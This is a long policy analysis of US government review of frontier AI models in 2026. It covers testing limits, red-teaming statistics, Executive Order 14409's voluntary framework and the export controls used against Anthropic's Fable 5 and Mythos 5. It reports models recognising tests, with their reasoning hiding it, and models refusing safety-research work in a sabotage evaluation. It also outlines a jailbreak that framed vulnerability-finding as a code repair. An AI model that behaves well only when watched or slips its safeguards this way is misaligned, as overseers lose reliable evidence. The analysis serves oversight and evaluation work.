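A test records what a model did under particular conditions, and the model may be capable of more. UK AISI thought Mythos 5 would probably have done better if it had been allowed to process more text on each attempt. Prompting a model to keep trying can also help. Anthropic ran ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets towards exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 out of 16 points on its own, and 10.75 when the testing software prompted it to continue each time it stopped early.

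That difference is small, but scores can change much more. By June, UK AISI described Mythos 5's 6 out of 10 on The Last Ones as matching Mythos Preview, although Mosk's earlier figure for Mythos Preview was 3 out of 10. Better prompting, a larger budget, a later version of Mythos Preview or luck could explain the change. For a model that succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 26% to 88%.

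Test conditions can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. UK AISI's ranges have no human defenders, and nothing happens when the model sets off an alarm. The Firefox test leaves out the browser's sandbox, a layer of protection that a real attacker would also have to defeat.

Some tests produce no clear answer. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an imaginary AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused the work. Refusing a task is not sabotage, but it prevents testers from seeing how the model would have behaved if it had accepted.

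Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates, and that its written reasoning did not always show this. More tests of the same kind do not solve this problem, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will pass any number of them.

Test results need interpretation. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but fell short of the company's threshold for novel ones. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A government reviewer with the same results could reasonably have concluded that the model met the threshold.

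Finally, a developer can change the product after the test. Two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic updated its description of a safeguard against using the model to build rival AI systems, because it had changed how the safeguard worked. By the end of June it had also added a classifier to block the jailbreak that had led the government to suspend the model. The new classifier stopped that technique in over 99% of cases but blocked more harmless requests. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, as a serious review would have to do whenever a developer makes an important change.

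### What 3,000 failed attacks can prove

Suppose testers attack a model 3,000 times and never succeed. To see how reassuring this is, assume for now that every attempt has the same small chance of success, *p*, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the others.

The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If *p* were any higher, such a long run of failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Solving

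(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 3,000 failures, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is 1,000 successes in a million attempts. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one success in a million would take three million failures in a row.

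If the true success rate equals the rule's bound, a second group that makes another 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be confident that attackers have less than a 5% chance of success, testers have to make about 60 times as many attempts as the attackers will. That is hard to do before launching a product like Fable 5, which went to hundreds of millions of people.

### Fable 5's red-teaming record

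Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that governments, private organisations and the company's own staff attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that none found a universal jailbreak. If the total was 3,000 hours, then by the rule of three, the result is consistent with as many as one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of work. A hundred attackers could reach 1,000 hours by working ten hours each.

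The total also combines very different kinds of testing, as the system card shows.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions; sometimes several steps of an attack |
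| Trajectory Labs, a private tester | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days each | One Firefox attack and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns of conversation per run | 5% of short hacking tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

The largest test consisted of 100,000 attempts on a different model with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. The results give an upper bound of about 30 universal jailbreaks per million attempts for that model. The private bounty tested Fable 5 itself. If each of its 2,000 submissions counts as one attempt, the bound is 1,500 per million, which is 50 times weaker.

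All these bounds assume that attempts are independent, but real attacks are not. Testers often try variations on the same few ideas. If 3,000 attempts were 100 minor variations on each of 30 ideas, they would be closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to almost 10%. Attackers also learn from earlier attempts. UK AISI's staff first got answers to single questions and then built on the same jailbreak to get several steps of an attack, so their later attempts had a better chance than their first.

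Skill matters more than the number of attempts. The public bounty produced two narrow successes in about 1,000 hours, whereas UK AISI had a partial jailbreak within a few hours. The bounty's participants also could not automate their attacks through an API or rewind a conversation after a block. A criminal group with skilled staff and its own software might do much better than the average participant. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it, so one success may lead to thousands.

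Other differences favour the developer. Government testers may know how the safeguards work and see the classifier scores, but an ordinary attacker can do neither. Anthropic monitors Fable 5's traffic, and it can ban accounts or fix a weakness once it notices an attack. A real attacker may therefore get fewer tries than a tester, and a successful method may not work for long.

The result also depends on what counts as a success. Soon after the launch, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a claim that someone had jailbroken Fable 5. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is automatically rated 0.

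Comparing a model with those already available makes sense for judging the extra risk from that one model, but it could mislead a government that reviews models one at a time. If several companies release equally capable models, jailbreaking any one of them may give attackers little that the others don't already offer, even though together the models have made attacks much easier.

The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was harder to break than its earlier models. Anthropic's automated attacker completed far fewer tasks, and *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an independent study, found that Fable 5 resisted most attacks. The evidence does not show that the model is unbreakable, and Anthropic did not claim it was. The company expected its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but thought someone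 would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

The UK AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so a reviewer who demanded perfect safeguards would approve none of them. The institute also measures how much work a jailbreak takes, and found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. This measure is more useful to a reviewer than a pass or fail. If jailbreaking a model takes a week of expert work, the safeguards will stop most casual criminals, but probably not a foreign intelligence service.

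## Voluntary review in the United States, and how voluntary it is

CAISI can test a model only if its developer agrees. President Trump kept that requirement when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, but he put security agencies in charge of a much larger process. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set it up. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, was only one of the bodies they had to consult, and the order does not mention CAISI.

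### Section 3, clause by clause

Clause (a) determines which models the process covers. The agencies must develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, consults other officials and then decides whether a model qualifies.

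The EU and California base their thresholds on training compute, which a developer can calculate in advance. The order's benchmark instead measures ability, which answers Governor Newsom's objection to size-based tests, but its criteria are secret. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know beforehand whether their model meets the threshold, and that the criteria skip the public comment that usually precedes a federal standard. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that gave expert help with biological weapons but was mediocre at cyberattacks would fall outside the order.

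Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), developers can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. They can also work with the government to select "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The order gives two aims for this early access, promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but no other criteria for choosing partners. Under Section 2, agencies should help organisations including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models "where appropriate". Early access can be valuable, judging by the security gains of firms in Project Glasswing. Ropes & Gray warns that the framework may create a tiered system in which certain companies get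 preferential access to the best models.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. Just Security notes that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway without authority from an existing or new act of Congress.

Under clause (c), an agency cannot cite section 3 as its authority for licensing models, but it can still use its powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department could therefore force Fable 5 off the market ten days later without contradicting the order's text. Section 5 also states that the order gives no one an enforceable right, so a developer that felt pushed into a review could not sue merely because the order calls it voluntary.

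### The 30-day window

People often describe the order as giving the government 30 days with a model before its public release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework, refers to thirty days of exclusive access "before its release". In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) also counts the 30 days back from public release.

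The text instead gives the government access for up to 30 days before developers plan to release a model "to other trusted partners". The government gets access first, then the partners, then the public. The word "other" suggests that the government itself counts as a trusted partner.

The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 September and officials use the whole window. Partners could start using it on 1 October. If the partner preview then lasted six weeks, the public would get the model in mid-November, more than ten weeks after the government did. The order doesn't limit the length of the preview. It also sets no minimum for the government's access, so a developer could offer only three days. Nor does it specify what happens if testers find a serious problem on day 29.

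*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes an abandoned draft from May that would have given the government much longer, up to 90 days, also counted back from release to other trusted partners. The White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but cancelled it after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" that would threaten America's lead over China.

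The May plan was already voluntary, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), and Lennett reports that both versions ruled out licensing. The main change was a shorter window. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, supports the cut from 90 days, which it says is longer than a whole product cycle.

### GPT-5.6

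OpenAI was ready to launch its GPT-5.6 models before the agencies had finished the framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman discussed the models with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. The White House had already previewed the new model's abilities. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

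On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* announced that the government had asked the company to start with a limited preview for a few trusted partners. OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from users. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" on social media and said the company had planned an open launch.

Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing customers. OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which sounds as if it only notified officials. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers before they got access. If that is right, officials had a veto over who could use a commercial product.

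By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. OpenAI also said it had received approval from the government's leadership.

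Supporters of review see changes to a model before launch as one of its main potential benefits. But officials were making decisions about GPT-5.6 weeks before the deadline for the NSA's benchmark, so they may not have settled how to measure the model. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained to Politico of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system," according to PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, including a failure to hire the necessary experts.

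### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House confirmed that it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with more than ten companies at a closed meeting. They did not publish it, although the order classifies only the benchmarking process.

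Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on that meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. The order instead sets a threshold for hacking ability and doesn't distinguish between open and closed models.

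The policy exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it who are cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), published in the Daily Signal, reported that officials were considering adding them later. The exemption makes participation simpler for many smaller developers, but it also means the policy doesn't cover open-weight releases, which can't be reversed.

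While the government has a model, the framework limits who can access it and requires secure storage and detailed logs. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they will release. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to the released version but leaves less time to fix problems testers find. Various officials take part in the review, and Gao reports that the White House had not put any one department or person in full charge. A developer may therefore find it hard to tell when a review is over.

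Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that the framework would resemble evaluations already under way. It also predicted that companies that officials had not briefed would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Two weeks later, the White House science office had given it 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the pages revealed little beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions.

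On 30 October the government withheld everything else it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that describes the withheld records, which total 60 pages:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft executive order dated 24 May, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority
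- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, which identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model

The government withheld the messages in the last item on the grounds that the names come from confidential customer lists that officials had received for national security purposes. So the joint selection in clause (b) seems to work at least partly by companies submitting customer lists and officials clearing names. The earliest message is dated the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, which fits the report that OpenAI's customers needed clearance. But the index does not name the companies, and the government was also letting selected organisations back onto Anthropic's Mythos 5 around that time.

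The government's reasons for secrecy also seem to have changed. In August a White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified. In October the government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1, which protects classified information, and said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

Keeping the benchmark's hacking tasks secret is easy to defend, because publishing them would tell attackers something about what the government fears and let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. It is much harder to see the danger in publishing how long a review lasts, who decides when it ends and whether a company can appeal. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, groups that praised the administration's efforts on AI asked Trump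 to publish the framework.

### The autumn releases and the September accord

Protect Democracy told the court on 1 September that new frontier models were going through the review. By the end of that month, OpenAI had released Astra, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The evidence about how the government reviewed them is indirect. The White House's request that American testers go ahead of UK AISI suggests American testing was taking place. The withheld messages show officials were still clearing partners on 17 September.

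Neither fact shows how long officials had each model, whether they asked for changes or whether the NSA designated any of the models as covered. The messages stop in mid-September, so they don't cover later releases such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 in November. The public knows more about GPT-5.6 mainly because OpenAI disclosed the government's request and complained about it. If a company and the government both stay quiet, outsiders cannot tell whether a review went smoothly or never took place.

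On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed a second set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The accord's first known deadlines date from 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

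These deadlines concern how companies are run, and none depends on the launch of a particular model. The accord could bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois starts to require them in 2028. But the companies are due to hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are ready, so at first the auditors may have no common standard to apply. Unlike the Illinois law, a voluntary commitment carries no statutory penalty of its own, though the FTC might treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

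### Reasons to agree

A company may agree to a review because it wants one. Amodei supports binding tests, so Anthropic's cooperation is weak evidence that anyone pressured it. Other companies may agree for a benefit, such as free expert testing or a better reputation with customers. A company may also agree because it fears the government will use some other power against it if it refuses.

The difference between a benefit and a threat is whether declining a review leaves a company worse off than if the government had never proposed one. If CAISI offers to look for flaws in a model, a developer that declines misses out on some help but is otherwise no worse off. If officials hint that they may impose export controls on an unreviewed model, a developer that declines is worse off than before they raised the subject.

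The comparison is harder when the government is also a customer. Suppose federal agencies start buying only models that have been through the review. A developer that has never sold to the government gets a new opportunity if it accepts the review, while one that already depends on federal contracts could lose existing business if it declines. Both could truthfully call the review voluntary, but the second has much less freedom to refuse.

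A threat can work even if officials never state it. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, according to Protect Democracy. Every other developer then knew that the government could take a model off the market within hours. Whatever the reason for that decision, it made refusing the next request riskier.

OpenAI probably had mixed motives when it limited access to GPT-5.6 two weeks later. It had begun showing officials the model before Anthropic's suspension, so that preview looks fairly voluntary. The limit on customers does not, because OpenAI had planned an open launch and accepted the restriction despite objecting to it in public. A company can willingly let the government test a model and still feel unable to refuse when officials ask it to delay the launch.

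Companies can also feel pressure to participate without any threat. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary frameworks with many participants to become standards that everyone has to meet in practice. Once most large developers submit their models, a company that doesn't will have to explain why to customers and insurers, and perhaps to a court if something goes wrong. Unlike under licensing, however, a company willing to accept the damage to its reputation can still launch when it likes.

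### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime but argues that the steps together do, because the administration decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later frontier model, and the "green light" for GPT-5.6 as the point when government approval became formal practice.

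Critics with very different politics have reached similar conclusions. Lennett quotes Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute on "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that the White House runs a "soft compliance" system, in which a company has no room to refuse once officials consider its model a security risk.

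The administration rejects this description. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, presents the framework as a partnership in which Trump works "hand-in-hand with American industry". It repeats that the order authorises no licensing and adds that the administration does not pick winners and losers. Altman's account of a collaborative exchange partly supports the partnership view. So does the short delay, since a company that waits 13 days and improves its product in the meantime may have given up fairly little.

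Conner's argument is stronger in the case of GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to launch, officials asked it to wait, and it opened the model to everyone only after they agreed. In practice this was release approval, though no rule required it. OpenAI's good relations with the officials do not change that, since many companies get on well with their regulators.

The wider claim is harder to establish. A licensing system applies to a known class of products and has consequences for anyone who sells one without permission. The framework doesn't clearly define the models it covers, it appears to exempt open weights, and the public has not seen what happens to a company that declines. Conner's examples involve two companies, span less than a month, and predate the framework. Conner's own *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, says it is still unknown which models the framework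 covers.

Senator Bernie Sanders made nearly the opposite complaint, that the order "is voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans". Both complaints could be right. Informal pressure can restrict a company that fears retaliation while giving the public little protection, because no one outside the process can check whether officials found a danger or whether the company fixed it.

Several kinds of evidence would help to settle whether the review is voluntary.

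| Event | If the review is voluntary | If it is licensing in practice |
|---|---|---|
| A developer launches a covered model without a review | Officials may criticise it but take no action | Officials restrict the model or penalise the company elsewhere |
| The 30 days end without an answer | The developer goes ahead with its preview | The developer keeps waiting |
| Officials object to a name on a customer list | The developer can include that customer anyway | The developer has to drop the customer |
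| Officials ask a developer to delay a launch | They give their reasons and accept a refusal | They mention export controls or another power |

An open refusal would best show how voluntary the review is, but a developer has little reason to risk months of sales to find out how officials would react. If no company ever refuses, they could all be content with the review or all be afraid to refuse. The reaction to a single refusal could also be hard to interpret. If officials restricted an unreviewed model because it had enabled a serious attack, they might have done the same to a reviewed one.

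The legal authority the government needs also depends on whether companies are really free to decline review. If they are, it needs little special authority to test the models they hand over. Otherwise, it needs a law that lets it require the review, not just a draft executive order.

The withheld records could answer several of these questions. The seven-page framework may specify what happens when the 30 days run out, and the 46 pages of messages to companies may show whether officials ever removed a customer from a list. The government could disclose both answers without revealing the cyber benchmark. It says it cannot reasonably separate any part of the records for release, and by early November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on that position.

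## Export controls used to withdraw a model: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department claimed legal authority under export controls when it forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026. These controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. The US government had never before used them to withdraw a commercial AI product, and lawyers still disagree about whether the law allowed it.

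### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Accounts differ on whether the government had agreed to the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). But an official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to delay and that the company declined (Uren, *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, 2026). The executive order's review process did not exist yet, so the government may not have made a formal decision.

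On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and raised the possibility of a jailbreak. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

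The letter left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreigners in the United States, such as tourists and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone, including UK AISI, which was still evaluating them.

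Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington the following Monday. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline until Anthropic reopened it to the public on 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew all the controls.

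The government seems to have kept some influence over Mythos 5 after the export controls ended. On the day Lutnick withdrew them, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on which other Project Glasswing partners could regain access to the model.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes his post of 13 June. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or take the model down, and that Amodei had refused. The administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly", according to Sacks, and wanted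 to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. He considered any jailbreak that let people operate a cyberweapon serious by definition.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to repair flaws in a particular body of code. It says the flaws the company had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding.

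Anthropic later confirmed that the technique came from Amazon researchers and that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company tried the same task on at least eight other models, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports her conclusion that the model refused to look for security problems but would repair the same code, and that a repair can reveal where the flaw was. Moussouris thought this could help attackers but was also the most valuable thing a model could do for defenders. She warned that any attempt to block it would weaken the model for defence. Anthropic's new classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often, which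 partly supports her warning.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5 was good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on the seriousness of the jailbreak. However, the company's comparison shows only that Amazon's examples were within reach of weaker models, not what the same technique would have produced on harder code. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, proposes a test that would settle this. Testers would choose an exploitable flaw in real, unrepaired software that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models cannot, then check whether the technique lets someone find it with Fable 5. Neither side has published such a test.

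The two sides also differ on how Anthropic responded. Anthropic's two main posts about the episode do not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model before the letter arrived. Uren, who is fairly critical of the government's process, still thinks the company should have agreed to reassess its safeguards. The LessWrong commentary considers the jailbreak claim baseless but similarly argues that a developer should take a model down before disputing the request, because a future request might be well founded.

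A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House acted partly on a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

The government has not published its own technical evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet by Anthropic's account, CAISI thought highly of even the original safeguards. Without the evaluation, nobody outside government can tell whether CAISI changed its mind after a longer look or the decision rested on something else.

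Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked for that evidence on 18 June. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked, among other things, who had tested the model, whether the department had held other models to the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

### What Anthropic agreed to

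Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by a law firm. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement of the relaunch is more specific:

- For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give chosen government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. They can test both before broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
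- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and share the new safeguards so that they can test them. It will also share its threat reports before publication and join the federal clearinghouse for software flaws created under the June executive order.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
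- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

The first commitment comes closest to a pre-release review, but it does not specify how long officials have to examine a model or what happens if they object. Anthropic did not promise to wait for approval. It also did not explain who decides whether a model advances the relevant abilities enough to qualify.

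Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic could then lose the right to sell its best model to foreigners, which in June meant losing every customer, whereas a company that breaks California's frontier law risks a fine. Spencer Fane points out that the precise terms are secret and that the letter provides for no hearing or appeal.

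### The letter's two legal grounds

Most export controls are public rules. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular exports. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about products bound for China. The letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and often come before a general rule. They usually concern dealings with specific parties, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and a letter covering every foreigner was new.

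The licence requirement had the same effect as an order to halt the service. Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences, but a consumer service with hundreds of millions of users cannot wait for officials to clear its foreign customers.

The first legal ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The provision allows interim controls on emerging technology and expressly mentions "informing a person that a license is required for export". That wording helps the government because it fits what Lutnick did. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

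However, according to the official text on GovInfo, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, the president is to run a regular process in which several departments, including Defense, Energy and State, identify technologies essential to national security. The process must include public notice and comment. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed this process.

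Kessler testified that no interagency review was necessary because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments. That may well be true of the review of individual licences, but it does not show that anyone ever identified Anthropic's models, or a category that includes them, as an emerging technology under subsection (a).

The second ground was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a rule about military intelligence. Paragraph (b), as published by BIS, lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, the military intelligence services of certain countries. The list includes China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, plus countries in two other restricted groups, but not Canada or France.

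The government's best argument probably rests on the word "diversion". A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Toronto, so a control limited to users in China would be easy to evade. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using this rule to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. An American front company could also divert access, which makes nationality a poor test of the danger. And if the government can treat every foreign customer as a possible front, it is hard to see what limit the word "specific" still imposes.

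### Whether a model's reply is an export

Both grounds apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. If a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5, running on a server in Virginia, to repair some software, the request enters the United States, the model generates an answer there, and the answer goes back to Canada. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on which of these steps the law counts.

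Model weights are the easiest part to bring under export controls because they are the technology itself. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them the "cleanest fit" for such controls. Sending the weights to a data centre in Ireland would be an ordinary export. But the weights stay on the server when someone uses a hosted model, so a control on weights alone would not affect a programmer in Toronto who uses the model that way.

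The export control could affect Anthropic's staff because the deemed-export rule treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa handles the weights in San Francisco, Anthropic may have exported them to Canada. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5.

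The replies do cross the border. Export rules define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use an item, so a reply that helps someone build a restricted hacking tool could arguably qualify, though most replies clearly would not. Rozenshtein argues that to justify cutting off all foreign access on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous replies. The factual dispute over the jailbreak therefore also matters legally, because the jailbreak is poor evidence for a blanket ban if it produced nothing that weaker, unrestricted models could not produce.

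Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two further objections to the theory based on the models' replies. First, Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement on the models themselves and did not mention individual outputs or the controlled items they might help to build. Second, the outputs did not exist yet, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

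The government's case is weakest on remote access to the model, which is what the letter cut off. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Fable 5 users do not receive the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown notes that industry has relied on these opinions and that they are still on the bureau's website.

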